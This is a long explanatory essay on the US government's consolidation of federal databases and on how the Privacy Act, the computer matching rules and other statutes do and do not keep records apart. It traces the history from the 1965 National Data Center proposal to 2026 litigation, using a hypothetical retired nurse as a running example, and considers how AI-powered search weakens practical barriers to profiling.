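# Merging Government Databases for AI Analysis and the Weakening of Protections Based on Keeping Records Apart

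## Why government records were kept apart

The United States government holds records on nearly everyone in the country in many separate systems. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps tax returns, the Social Security Administration keeps earnings histories, and the Department of Veterans Affairs keeps medical notes. None of them may freely read the others' files. The Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how federal agencies collect, keep, use and disclose records about individuals, made this separation partly a legal requirement. Since 2025 the federal government has been joining many of these records, while artificial intelligence (AI) has made joined records far more useful for finding and judging people.

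Several federal agencies hold records on a retired nurse in Ohio who came from the Philippines in the 1980s and later became a citizen. The IRS has her income and the names of the dependents she claimed. Medicare, the federal health program for older people, has the bills for her treatment, including a year of visits to a psychiatrist. The Social Security Administration pays her pension and has her earnings for each year of her working life. The immigration service has her old applications, with the names and addresses of relatives. Each of these collections is a data silo, a set of records that one agency holds for one purpose and closes to others by default. Consolidation means making records from separate systems usable together, either by copying them into one store or by linking the systems so that one query reaches all of them. Either way, an official who enters the nurse's Social Security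 number can see her pension, psychiatric bills and immigration file at once.

Purpose limitation restricts the merging of government records because it bars agencies from using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. Medicare has a psychiatrist's bills so that it can pay them. An immigration officer who used those bills to question a patient's fitness for citizenship would be using them for a different purpose.

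The principle has a practical basis as well as a moral one, because people give fuller answers when they know how far those answers will be shared. Early census takers found that citizens tolerated a head count but resisted questions about income or family life. Governments responded by creating statistical records and promising not to use their contents against any particular person, giving up some power in exchange for information. The Social Security Board took a similar approach in 1937, when its first regulation barred staff from disclosing anyone's records.

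In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos" as far as the law allows. Supporters of consolidation want fewer wrong payments, less duplicated work and faster service. Opponents want to protect people from dossiers (files that gather everything the state holds on one person) and from officials who would misuse them.

### The National Data Center

The best-known early plan to pool federal records came from economists. In April 1965, a committee led by Richard Ruggles of Yale proposed a National Data Center, where researchers could use data the public had already paid to collect. According to *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013), the committee found over 600 major data sets at 20 statistical agencies, stored on roughly 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers had trouble getting access to the data or even learning what existed.

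The Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, hired a consultant named Edgar Dunn to review the proposed data center. Dunn concluded that storing records was a smaller part of the job than linking related records across files, which researchers had no way to do. A task force under the economist Carl Kaysen endorsed the center in October 1966, arguing that it would save money and spare the public from answering the same questions repeatedly. The Bureau, Dunn, and the task force all intended the center for statistical use only.

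But to link a person's records across files, a center has to know who the person is. Kaysen acknowledged to a Senate subcommittee in 1967 that the center would need to identify individual respondents in some way, probably by Social Security number. A center built to produce averages would therefore have the information needed to compile files on individuals, with rules and promises separating the two uses. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan quotes Kaysen's testimony in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a ruling on a recent merged database.

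Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat whose House subcommittee held hearings in July 1966, acknowledged the Bureau's position that it did not intend to compile dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". Those who proposed the center could not explain how it differed from a system for compiling dossiers, and Dunn later called his thin treatment of privacy "a gigantic oversight". Time wrote that Gallagher and his allies saw the center as a "computerized fact vampire".

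The Bureau retreated in 1967 and agreed that the center would hold only statistical summaries and samples, never records on the whole population. Gallagher's subcommittee still recommended in August 1968 that the government postpone the project until someone had worked out how to protect privacy. By 1970 the discussion was over, according to Holt, in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*

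The critics defeated the data center by warning of dossiers that nobody had planned to create. That doesn't refute their argument, because Gallagher was talking about later officials and later pressures. Kaysen answered that the dangers were unlikely enough for the gains in knowledge to outweigh them. Both men were making forecasts, and neither forecast was tested because the center never opened. Some of the alarm also came late. In 1968 a writer in Look magazine noted that agencies could already match their data with one another's, which in effect gave them a data center.

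### Fair information practices and the Privacy Act

The debate soon widened from one proposed center to the question of how any organization should handle computerized records. In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, published HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. Many of its members had begun without much sense of urgency. After hearing more than 100 witnesses they proposed a legal code resting on five principles, the core of what people now call fair information practices:

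- No organization may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must have a way to learn what a record contains about them and how the organization uses it.
- People must have a way to stop information obtained for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must have a way to correct their records.
- Organizations must make sure that data are reliable for the intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

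The consent rule is a strict form of purpose limitation. Congress later settled for a looser rule, which lets an agency disclose a record without consent if the new purpose is compatible with the original purpose.

The committee also distinguished among administrative records (such as a license or benefit claim), intelligence records (such as a police investigative file), and statistical records (such as a census form). It wanted organizations to keep the three kinds apart and to move data between them only under controlled conditions. The committee reasoned that when a detail from a benefit claim enters an investigator's file, neither the claimant nor the investigator knows what purpose it may someday serve, so the investigator has a motive to keep everything.

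Caspar Weinberger, then the HEW secretary, made the government's case in his foreword. He wrote that social services had treated families' problems as if they were separate from one another. He wanted agencies to work together, and he wanted welfare payments to reach the people who qualified for them and nobody else. This would probably mean more centralized records, which he acknowledged was a "double-edged sword". People who argue for consolidation today make many of the same points, including the complaint about fragmentation.

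Watergate created political pressure for the Privacy Act of 1974. The scandal exposed illegal surveillance of individuals by federal agencies, and the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* lists that surveillance among Congress's concerns, along with the government's growing use of computers. The McCarthy era also influenced Congress. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Submission on Rep. Trahan Request* describes how officials in that era used secret files on private citizens to support loyalty inquiries and deportations. Judge Sooknanan quotes members of Congress who wanted to make it "legally impossible" for the government to assemble a "1984" dossier on a citizen.

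It was doubtful from the start that the Act they passed could do that. Ozer (2025) argues in *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* that the HEW committee and then Congress chose procedures, such as notice and correction, over limits on what the government may collect. The committee had also wanted its code to bind private companies, but Congress and the Ford White House compromised on a law that covered only federal agencies.

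### Matching begins

The new law still let agencies combine records on a large scale, as HEW itself soon showed. In 1977 the department ran Project Match, which compared the federal payroll with the rolls of Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash welfare program. Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, describes it as one of the first well-known cases of a federal agency matching data. *Time* reported that the department's computers spent three months comparing 1.8 million civilian employees with welfare recipients in 21 states and found 26,334 names on both lists.

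A name on both the payroll and welfare lists proves little, since a low-paid employee with children might qualify for help. In an earlier pilot, computers produced 216 raw hits among HEW's 6,000 employees in Washington. Of these, 77 people were ineligible for welfare and another 39 were receiving too much. A little more than half the hits therefore involved a wrong payment, which was a respectable yield for a first attempt. The pilot also used payroll records, which the government kept to pay salaries, to investigate its employees.

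Agencies' use of matching then grew faster than anyone's knowledge of it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986), based partly on a survey of federal agencies, found that only 3 of 37 agency respondents reported weighing costs against benefits before a match, and 4 of 37 afterward. The office, which advised Congress on technology, warned that searches, matches and networks were leading rapidly to a "de facto national database" on most Americans, with the Social Security number as its key. In 1988 a House committee said it knew of no match that the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure had prevented. Congress responded that year by amending the Act to require written agreements and other safeguards for certain kinds of matching.

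### Separation by design and by accident

The Privacy Act did little to stop matching, partly because it was passed in 1974, when practical obstacles also kept records apart. Most federal record systems were still on paper, and the few computers stored and retrieved information without exchanging it. An official could in theory compare two agencies' files by hand, but there were too many records for this to be practical. A year earlier, the HEW committee had called the prospect of a master file on nearly everybody "currently remote", because unrelated files had different structures and often too little information to match people with certainty. Cost was also an obstacle, as was organizations' determination to guard their own turf.

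The nurse in Ohio has thus had two kinds of protection that look alike from outside. The first is separation by design, where lawmakers make a rule that one agency should not have free use of what she tells another. The second is separation by accident, which results from paper folders, incompatible formats and offices that dislike sharing. Only the rules were meant to protect her, but for years these practical obstacles may have protected her more.

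The distinction between accidental and deliberate separation partly helps the government's case. If two benefit offices cannot exchange a change of address because their computers date from different decades, nobody's rights depend on the defect, and the nurse has to fill in the same form twice. Accidental separation can even shield the government from public scrutiny. The HEW committee noted that the obstacles to compiling dossiers also hampered reporters and citizens' groups trying to find out how agencies made decisions. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) quotes Elon Musk, the former leader of the Department of Government Efficiency, complaining that government "databases don't talk to each other". His complaint did not distinguish between databases that nobody had connected and those whose connection Congress had restricted.

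Critics have a good reply even where the separation was an accident, because the Privacy Act protects people less once an agency can exchange whole systems of records. Congress wrote the Act for agencies that handled records one at a time, as the Office of Technology Assessment observed, and it left individuals to monitor how agencies used their files. John Pemberton, the director of the American Civil Liberties Union, had already told a symposium in 1968 that people could no longer rely on the inefficiency of governments and companies to protect their privacy.

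### When searching was expensive

Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the privacy people have when records about them are hard to find and gather. The Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, when it allowed the FBI to withhold a man's criminal history from journalists. Much of the information in such a history is already public in courthouses and police stations around the country, but the Court held that a computerized summary in one place affected the man's privacy differently.

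The HEW committee had described the effect in 1973 using the National Driver Register, a federal list of people whose licenses a state had denied or withdrawn. Before the register existed, an Illinois official who wanted to know about an applicant's record elsewhere had to ask every other state. States therefore tended to check only blatantly suspicious cases and presumably missed many frauds. With the register, an official could get an answer within 24 hours from a single query, and most states found it easier to check every applicant than to pick out the suspicious ones.

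The computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day. Staff cut these by hand to about 500 probable ones, of which roughly three quarters were correct. By those figures, the register caught some 375 people a day who had misrepresented themselves and wrongly flagged 125 others, who might then have to prove that no state had taken their license. At least one state put the whole burden of proof on the applicant. Officials had looked for a reason to suspect someone before they searched because searches were expensive, and they no longer needed one once searches became cheap.

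Computers of that period could compare names and numbers, but only a person could make sense of a psychiatrist's note or an asylum statement. The committee described a health system on an Indian reservation that held about 3,500 characters, or some 600 words, on each patient. If the government had a file of that length on each of 340 million people, reading them all once at 250 words a minute would occupy nearly 7,000 full-time employees for a year, and they would have to repeat most of the work for each new question. Real files are often much longer. No agency had that many staff to spare, so the cost of labor was a safeguard, although it was not written into any statute.

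AI systems that read ordinary language remove most of the cost of searching through written records. According to Brookings, former federal employees told two journalists at The Atlantic that officials could identify people who have seen a therapist, cut off benefits to anyone who once earned a high salary, or combine government files with purchased location data to work out a critic's associates. These scenarios are hypothetical and are not evidence that anyone has carried them out, but an agency holding the joined records could now attempt them without hiring thousands of readers. Auditors benefit too, because they can search letters and case notes for wrong payments that Project Match could not find when its computers compared only names and numbers.

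## How the Privacy Act restricts sharing, and its exceptions

As searching takes less effort, people depend more on the written rules that keep records apart, and the Privacy Act is the broadest of these. Its central rule, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, bars an agency from disclosing a record from a system of records to any person or another agency without the written consent of the individual it concerns. The rule has thirteen exceptions.

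The rule applies only to records in a "system of records", a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or other identifier. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020), a digest of the case law, calls this "perhaps the single most important Privacy Act concept". The Act mostly does not cover a file that an agency never looks up by name or other identifier, however private its contents.

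Courts don't accept implied consent, but a broad signed release can permit extensive disclosure. The Department of Justice cites a 2001 case in which a man had signed a general release as part of a job application. Eight years after he signed it, that release allowed the disclosure of all 466 pages of his veterans' claims file in a union dispute.

### Duties to the people in the files

An agency that creates or changes a system of records must publish a system of records notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must state whose records the system holds, what kinds of records they are, where they come from, how the agency stores them, and how people can see and contest their own. It must also list every routine use, which is a disclosure made without the person's consent for a purpose compatible with the purpose for which the record was collected. An official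 who willfully keeps a system without this notice commits a misdemeanor and can be fined up to $5,000.

The public has 30 days to comment before a new routine use takes effect. Barnes and Bernstein (2026) point out in *The “Routine Use” Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* that the agency must consider the comments but doesn't have to acknowledge them or explain why it rejected them. The agency also doesn't have to write to people whose data it already holds. The retired nurse in Ohio would have to follow the Federal Register to learn that Medicare planned a new use for her psychiatric bills.

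Other duties restrict consolidation more directly. An agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose that a statute or presidential order requires. When information could lead to a decision against someone, the agency must collect it from that person "to the greatest extent practicable". Congress hoped to discourage agencies from deciding claims using another agency's files without asking the claimant. Both duties are open to argument, because a president can supply the necessary purpose by signing an order, and officials can argue that questioning millions of people individually is impracticable.

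The Act also requires that records an agency uses to make a decision about someone be accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair. Before sending a record outside the government, an agency must make reasonable efforts to check it, but Congress did not require this check when the recipient is another federal agency. A wrong citizenship code can therefore pass from one agency to the next without anyone checking it. The agency that acts on the code is then responsible for its accuracy, even though it had no part in creating it.

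The firmest of these duties bars an agency from keeping a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, such as speech, worship or protest. The agency may keep such a record only if a statute or the person expressly authorizes it, or if it is pertinent to an authorized law enforcement activity. In *Albright v. United States* (1980), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the limit to a videotape of a staff meeting that officials had kept in an envelope with nobody's name on it. The court held that merely collecting such a record could break the law, whether or not the record belonged to a system of records. In 2019 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that a record must be pertinent to law enforcement both when officials collect it and while they keep it.

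Regional appeals courts often disagree about the Act. The D.C. Circuit's rulings have extra influence because anyone may bring a Privacy Act suit in Washington.

### Sharing inside an agency

The need-to-know exception lets an agency's own staff see a record if they need it for their duties. Its reach depends on what counts as an agency, and Congress wanted the term to have its "broadest statutory meaning". The FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration can share files because both belong to the Department of Justice. The Department of Homeland Security likewise contains both the office that decides citizenship applications and the one that carries out deportations. A deportation officer may see the nurse's old immigration file without her consent if it would help him do his job.

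Barnes and Bernstein explain that the duties of the officer receiving a file need not be compatible with the purpose for which the government collected it. The department doesn't have to announce or log the disclosure. Purpose limitation therefore does little to restrict sharing within a department, and the size of a data silo depends partly on how the government organizes its departments.

The need-to-know exception has limits. One appeals court let IRS employees sue because the agency had disclosed the names of staff who had not bought savings bonds, so that colleagues could solicit them. Another court held that "quelling rumors and gossip" is not a need to know. But courts have extended the exception to some contractors, and guidance from 1975 allows an agency to share records with someone it borrows from another agency for a temporary task force. Most of the rulings the Department of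 Justice collected concern one employee's file and a few colleagues, so they were of limited help to judges in 2025, when officials began seeking access to whole databases.

### Routine use and the meaning of "compatible"

A routine use is a disclosure outside the agency. Barnes and Bernstein give several examples. An agency may send employee data to the contractor that processes its payroll. Medicare may give records to prosecutors pursuing fraud, even though it collected them to pay for treatment. The IRS may help health officials determine who qualifies for children's health insurance, because a later law requires it.

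Barnes and Bernstein call the exception a "policy escape valve" for cases where consent won't work. They have a point, since few people committing fraud would agree to let Medicare report them. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a 2026 plan by the Office of Congresswoman Trahan to rewrite the Act, would nonetheless abolish both the routine use and need-to-know exceptions on the ground that they have "enabled systematic abuse".

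Much of the dispute is about the word "compatible", which Congress did not define. The strict reading comes from *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989). Navy investigators looked into possible crimes by a Marine Corps reservist and volunteered their file to his civilian employer, the immigration service. The investigation was preliminary and had not found him guilty of anything. The Third Circuit ruled the disclosure unlawful because the Navy had gathered the records to investigate a crime, while the employer would use them to judge his fitness for a job. The court required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the two purposes, so the file's relevance to the employer was not enough.

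The D.C. Circuit suggested a looser reading of "compatible" in 1993, in a case about the Postal Service giving employee information to a union. The court reasoned that, in ordinary usage, a disclosure is compatible if it would not "actually frustrate the purposes" for which the agency collected the information. It left open whether the stricter test should apply outside labor disputes. One judge on the panel objected that the meaning of "compatible" should not change with the recipient. A trial judge in Washington later applied the stricter test to the FBI.

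Suppose Medicare gives the nurse's address to immigration officers who are looking for her nephew. Under *Britt*, this disclosure would probably not be allowed, since paying for treatment has little in common with finding someone to deport. Under the looser reading, the government could argue that Medicare will keep paying her bills as before. She might reply that patients who fear such disclosures will avoid doctors or give false addresses, which would frustrate Medicare's purpose. A judge would then need evidence of whether patients do this.

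A disclosure made as a routine use must also fit the wording the agency published. In a case from around 2008, the Department of Transportation's inspector general had sent the names, Social Security numbers and birth dates of about 45,000 pilots to the inspector general of the Social Security Administration. The published routine use covered records that indicated a possible violation of law. The court found that the pilots' records did not indicate one, because the investigators were sharing the data to find out whom to suspect. Higher courts later reversed the decision on other grounds. The same problem arises whenever an agency relies on this type of routine use to hand over everyone's records in search of a few offenders.

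An agency can avoid that problem by publishing a broader routine use, and courts generally defer to agencies' readings of their own notices. This is harder to do for old records. In *Covert v. Harrington* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that the Department of Energy could not rely on a routine use it had not mentioned on the security questionnaires its workers filled out. The D.C. Circuit has endorsed the principle. By that reasoning, a routine use written in 2025 should not apply to a form the nurse completed in 1986. But a California judge has accepted general references to the Federal Register as sufficient notice, so an old form with vague wording might be enough.

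### Law enforcement requests and exempt systems

Congress wrote a separate exception for law enforcement. An agency may release a record for an authorized civil or criminal investigation if the head of the investigating agency asks in writing and specifies which part of the record they want and why. Agency heads can delegate the power to make these requests, but only to fairly senior officials. The agency that releases the record must log the disclosure, but it doesn't have to show that entry to the person concerned, even if they ask who has received their records.

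Many agencies also have routine uses that allow them to send law enforcement any record indicating a possible crime. Critics argue that these let agencies avoid the stricter conditions of the law enforcement exception. According to the Department of Justice, nobody has ever won a challenge on that basis.

The Act is weaker still for records that end up in investigators' files. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and agencies whose main work is enforcing criminal law can issue rules exempting certain systems from much of the Act, including the duties to collect information directly from the people concerned and keep it accurate, and people's rights to see and correct their records. The ban on unauthorized disclosure and the First Amendment limit still apply. A narrower set of exemptions covers other investigative files, including background checks for federal jobs. If an error in a benefit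 claim is copied into an exempt criminal file, the claimant may have no right to correct it there, even after correcting the original.

### People the Act leaves out

The Act protects "individuals", defined as United States citizens and lawful permanent residents. The nurse gained its protection when she got her green card, and she would have lost it if the government had revoked her status before she became a citizen. People on student or work visas, asylum seekers and people without legal status generally have no rights under the Act. A 2015 law lets citizens of certain foreign countries sue under some of the Act's provisions.

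Many systems hold records on both groups. The nurse's immigration file, for example, may include relatives who never left the Philippines. Guidance from 1975 encourages agencies to treat such a system as if the Act covered everyone in it, but only the records about citizens and permanent residents have to comply. The people immigration officers are most likely to seek therefore often have the least protection. But an agency that hands over a whole database to find them also exposes citizens' records, to which the Act applies in full.

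The Act binds only federal executive agencies and the contractors that run record systems for them. It mostly does not cover state governments, private companies, or White House offices that only advise the president. An agency's disclosure of a record to one of these must still be lawful, but the recipient may have no further duties under the Act.

### Files that nobody looks up by name

Suppose an agency has a shared folder of two million letters, emails and case notes that nobody has indexed by name. It gives its staff a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to search the folder and answer questions. None of the cases in the Department of Justice digest deals with such a tool, but several older cases about searching are similar.

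The leading case is *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996). The department kept databases of grant proposals from businesses, each listing a contact person. It admitted that it could look up proposals by that person's name but had little reason to. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the databases were not a system of records for the contact people, because an agency must actually retrieve records by name, not merely be able to. In 2012 a trial judge applied this reasoning to the case of a woman who had searched her agency's shared drive for her own name and found files containing her medical information. The judge ruled that the drive was not a system of records because the agency had not set it up for looking people up and there was no evidence that staff used it that way.

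If an officer asks the language model what the folder contains about the nurse, he is retrieving information by her name. Once his colleagues regularly do the same, the folder probably becomes a system of records, and the agency must publish a notice about it. The *Henke* court added that when an agency compiles information mainly to investigate people, "even a few retrievals" by name may be enough to create a system of records.

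The officer could instead ask which people from the Philippines have mentioned seeing a psychiatrist. The model might return a list that includes the nurse, although the officer never typed her name or number. Courts have held that the Act doesn't cover records that staff find by date, job description or the details of a gun. A search by nationality and medical history looks similar. If courts treated it the same way, the Act would not apply even when the search exposed hundreds of people, though it would apply to a search for one named person. The Act might apply again if the officer then looked up each name.

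Court rulings narrow this gap. In a 2005 case about a summary of investigative records, the Fifth Circuit held that information from a covered system stays protected when someone copies it into a file that isn't covered. Medicare's bills would not lose their protection against disclosure just because someone put them in the folder. Some courts have also warned agencies not to avoid the Act by deliberately filing records under something other than a name. The gap is widest for material that was never in a system of records, such as office email.

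In 2001 the Fifth Circuit described the narrow definition as a compromise between giving people access to their records and sparing agencies the "burdensome task" of searching every file for a mention of someone's name. That justification is weaker now that a language model can do the searching, but judges still have to apply the statute's wording, which refers to how an agency retrieves records. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan argues that the law should regulate the purposes for which agencies use data rather than the systems that hold it.

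### Whether a score is a record

AI tools also produce new information about people, such as an estimate of how likely someone is to have committed fraud. Such an estimate is a record under the Act only if it is about an individual, contains a name or other identifier, and is maintained by an agency. Appeals courts disagree about when information is "about" an individual. The Second, Third and Fourth Circuits accept almost any personal information linked to an identifier, even an out-of-date address. The Ninth and Eleventh require that the information reflect some quality or characteristic of the person. The D.C. and Fifth Circuits are in between, requiring only that the information actually be about the person.

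A fraud score stored next to the nurse's name would probably pass all of these tests, because it is a judgment about her honesty. An inference that an agency could draw but hasn't yet is a harder case. In *Tobey v. National Labor Relations Board* (1994), the D.C. Circuit considered a computer system that tracked cases and identified the examiner assigned to each one. Managers could apparently combine its data with other information to draw conclusions about an examiner's performance. The court held that this possibility did not make the files records about the examiners. By the same logic, data that would let an AI system infer a person's illness or religion may not count as a record about that person until someone makes the inference.

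Some software calculates a score when an official opens a case, then deletes the score afterward. The Act defines "maintain" to include using and disseminating information, which suggests that even a temporary score could be a record. In 1982, the Fifth Circuit held that a supervisor's private notes can become records once an agency uses them in an employment decision, and a score that helped to deny someone a benefit seems comparable. But the Act doesn't require agencies to create records for people who ask to see them, so the nurse might have no way to obtain a deleted score.

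Even a stored score must belong to a system of records before most of the Act applies. Staff who work through cases from the highest score down are retrieving records by risk, not by name. The D.C. Circuit allows suits over inaccurate records outside such a system when the records lead to a decision against someone, but the Tenth Circuit has rejected that approach.

### Stricter rules for tax, Social Security and census records

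For some records, Congress decides which disclosures are allowed instead of leaving agencies to judge whether a disclosure is compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected. Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax returns and related information confidential unless the code provides an exception, and the IRS cannot create one by publishing a routine use. Congress has added many exceptions, including one for state tax authorities. In a criminal investigation unrelated to tax, officials generally need a judge's order to see a return, but the head of an agency can obtain some other information by written request. Willfully disclosing information in violation of these rules is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, while the Privacy Act's criminal penalties are only fines.

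Social Security records have been confidential by statute since 1939, but that law allows disclosures that the Social Security Administration's regulations permit. A newer, less flexible provision bars officials from disclosing Social Security numbers and related records that they obtained under laws enacted since October 1990. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the government had violated the Social Security Act's restrictions by connecting Social Security records to Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), the Department of Homeland Security's system for checking citizenship and immigration status.

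Title 13 of the U.S. Code gives census answers stronger protection than the Privacy Act does. Only sworn census staff may see an individual's answers, and they may use them only for statistics. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court held that litigants could not obtain the raw data, a protection the Privacy Act does not provide. The Privacy Act does let other agencies send identifiable records to the Census Bureau, which generally cannot share identifiable information outside the bureau.

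A law Congress passed in 2002 and reenacted in 2018 extends a similar promise to other official statistics. An agency that collects information under a pledge to use it only for statistics needs the respondent's informed consent to use or disclose it in identifiable form for anything else. Breaking the pledge is a felony. Anyone who proposed the National Data Center today could put its data under this law.

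## What the computer matching rules require and what they leave out

Until 1988 the Privacy Act had no rules for using computers to compare whole files of records about people. An agency that could justify sharing its records as a routine use could join a match like HEW's Project Match without showing that the match was worth the money. The Act also set no procedure for checking a hit before cutting someone's benefits. Congress addressed both problems in the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*, which amended the Privacy Act. The current version is in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 552a*.

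The rules apply to computer matching programs, which are computerized comparisons of records for one of a few purposes listed in the Act. These programs are common. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* lists the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Small Business Administration among the agencies that use them, and some programs compare millions of records.

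### One match from proposal to decision

Suppose the retired nurse's pension is so small that she also receives Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for older and disabled people with little money. Last winter she worked for six weeks at a veterans' hospital. The Social Security Administration now wants to compare its list of recipients with the Department of Veterans Affairs payroll to find people who earn too much to qualify.

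The two agencies must first sign a written agreement that gives the purpose of the match, the law that permits it, and an estimate of the savings. It must list each data element the computer will use, such as name, Social Security number and monthly pay, along with the approximate number of records and the start and end dates. It must also explain how the agencies will warn applicants that a computer may check their answers, how staff will verify hits, and when they will destroy the records. It must include what the agencies know about the accuracy of the records and give Congress's auditors access to check compliance. Social Security may not copy the payroll data or pass it on unless a law requires this or the match can't work otherwise.

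Each agency then submits the agreement to its Data Integrity Board, an internal body that must review and approve it. The head of the agency appoints senior officials to the board. The inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct at the agency, also sits on the board but cannot chair it. The board may approve the match only if a cost-benefit analysis shows that it will probably be worth the cost. But the board can waive the analysis in writing, and a match that a statute specifically requires doesn't need one the first time.

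If a board rejects a match, either agency can appeal to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The director can overrule the board if the match is lawful and in the public interest and there is adequate evidence that it will be cost-effective.

The agencies must also send the agreement to a committee in each house of Congress and wait 30 days before it takes effect. Anyone may ask for a copy. The Act requires a notice in the Federal Register only when a state or local government takes part, but agencies publish notices for purely federal matches too. One of these, *Privacy Act of 1974; Matching Program* (2026), announced a match between Social Security and Veterans Affairs. The public had a month to comment before the 18-month match began on May 11, 2026.

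The Act normally limits a matching agreement to 18 months. The board can then extend it for up to a year without another review if nothing about the match has changed and both agencies certify that they have followed the agreement. After 30 months at most, the agencies need a new agreement.

When the computer finds the nurse in both files, Social Security cannot cut her payment yet. It must independently verify how much she earned, whether she actually had the use of the money, and when. The dates matter because a payroll file might make six weeks of wages look like a permanent job. If the agency still thinks it is overpaying her, it must send her its findings and tell her that she can contest them. It must then wait for the response period in the program's own rules or, if there isn't one, for 30 days. An agency can act sooner only if it determines that waiting could endanger public health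 or safety. If Veterans Affairs has reason to believe that Social Security is skipping verification or notice, it must stop supplying records.

Congress loosened these protections in 1990. The original Act gave people at least 30 days to respond even if a program's own rules allowed less, and it required "an officer or employee" to verify each hit. The current text requires only that "the agency" do so. An agency could now argue that an AI system has verified a hit by looking the person up in a third database. It would have to persuade a judge that this lookup is the "investigation and confirmation of specific information" that the statute still requires. The 1990 changes also let a board waive verification if it is highly confident that the data are accurate and they show only who receives a benefit and how much, which would exclude the nurse's wages.

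### How well the boards work

There is little public evidence on how well the boards perform, and Congress is partly responsible. Every board must review its agency's matches each year and report any agreements it rejected, cost-benefit analyses it waived, and violations. The 1988 Act also required OMB to combine these reports into a regular account for Congress, with details of costs and benefits, but Congress dropped that requirement in 1998. The boards still report to OMB, and the public can request the reports, but anyone who wants to know how often boards refuse a match has to ask each agency separately.

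The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed matching in 2014. The Justice Department's *Defendants' Combined Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief in the lawsuit over SAVE, uses that review to argue that agencies have applied the rules inconsistently. Some wrote agreements for checks that may not have needed them. Homeland Security held that the rules apply only when a whole system of records is compared with another database. A board can refuse only what someone submits to it, so if agencies define a match differently, their boards oversee different activities.

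The boards' membership is another reason for doubt, because most members were appointed by, and work for, the head of the agency that wants the match. But they know the records well, and a board may persuade staff to fix a bad proposal before it comes to a vote, so a low refusal rate would not prove that a board approves everything. An auditor would have to compare early drafts with the approved agreements to see whether the board had changed them.

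### No authority for a national data bank

Section 9 of the 1988 Act addresses the old fear of a central file by providing that nothing in the amendments authorizes "a national data bank that combines, merges, or links information on individuals" from other agencies' systems, or "the direct linking of computerized systems of records". The amendments also do not authorize any match that other law does not already permit.

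Section 9 is a rule of construction, an instruction about how to read the Act. It prevents an agency from using the matching rules as legal authority to build a data bank, but it does not prohibit a data bank. An agency that wants to link its records with another agency's must find permission in another statute or in one of the Privacy Act's exceptions. Critics can reasonably cite section 9 as evidence that Congress did not want matching to grow into a national data bank, and a judge might give that some weight when an agency relies on a vaguely worded law. But the section has no penalty of its own, and Congress can authorize a data bank whenever it chooses.

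### Which comparisons count as matching

Most matching programs concern federal benefits. The Act covers comparisons that check whether people qualify for payments, grants, loans or other aid, or are following a program's rules. It also covers comparisons that help the government recover overpayments and debts.

The matching rules cover comparisons of federal personnel or payroll records for a wider range of purposes than comparisons of other records. *IRS Updates Privacy Act to Shield Taxpayer Data Better* (2026) describes a program that compares the names, email addresses and computer details of IRS staff and contractors to guard against data loss.

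Most other comparisons fall outside the definition, however serious the consequences. If immigration officers compare tax addresses with a list of people they want to deport, they are not checking anyone's eligibility for a benefit, so they don't need a matching agreement or a board's approval. They do still need an exception to the Privacy Act's ban on disclosure. The Department of Justice made a similar argument about SAVE, pointing out that voting is not a federal benefit. The League of Women Voters (2026) argued in its complaint that the government needed a matching agreement at least when it used the expanded system to check eligibility for benefits. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the government on other grounds.

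The nurse is therefore entitled to a letter and time to respond before a match reduces her monthly payment. The matching rules don't require either before election officials question her citizenship, or immigration officers look for her nephew at her house, because of a comparison.

### Comparisons that Congress excluded

The Act also excludes some comparisons that would otherwise count as matching, and its list of exclusions has grown from six to ten. Two cover statistics and research, as long as nobody may use the specific data to make decisions about particular people. Others cover much of tax administration, including data that the IRS shares with state tax authorities and the seizure of tax refunds to pay certain debts. Background checks for security clearances are also exempt.

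The exclusion for law enforcement applies only to an agency, or a part of one, whose main work is enforcing criminal law, and only after it has opened an investigation of a named person. FBI agents who were already investigating the nurse for benefit fraud could compare her payroll and benefit records without an agreement, but they could not use this exclusion to search everyone's benefit records for suspects. If they were looking for a crime unrelated to benefits, though, the search would probably fall outside the definition of matching, and they would not need the exclusion.

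An agency can also compare records from its own systems without an agreement, unless the purpose is to take action against federal personnel. As with the need-to-know exception, this gives large departments more freedom than small ones. In 2010 Congress added an exclusion for the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, and for its inspector general. Either can now look for potential fraud, waste and abuse by comparing the department's records with one another or with records from outside the federal government. The Inspector General Act separately exempts inspectors general across the government and agencies working with them.

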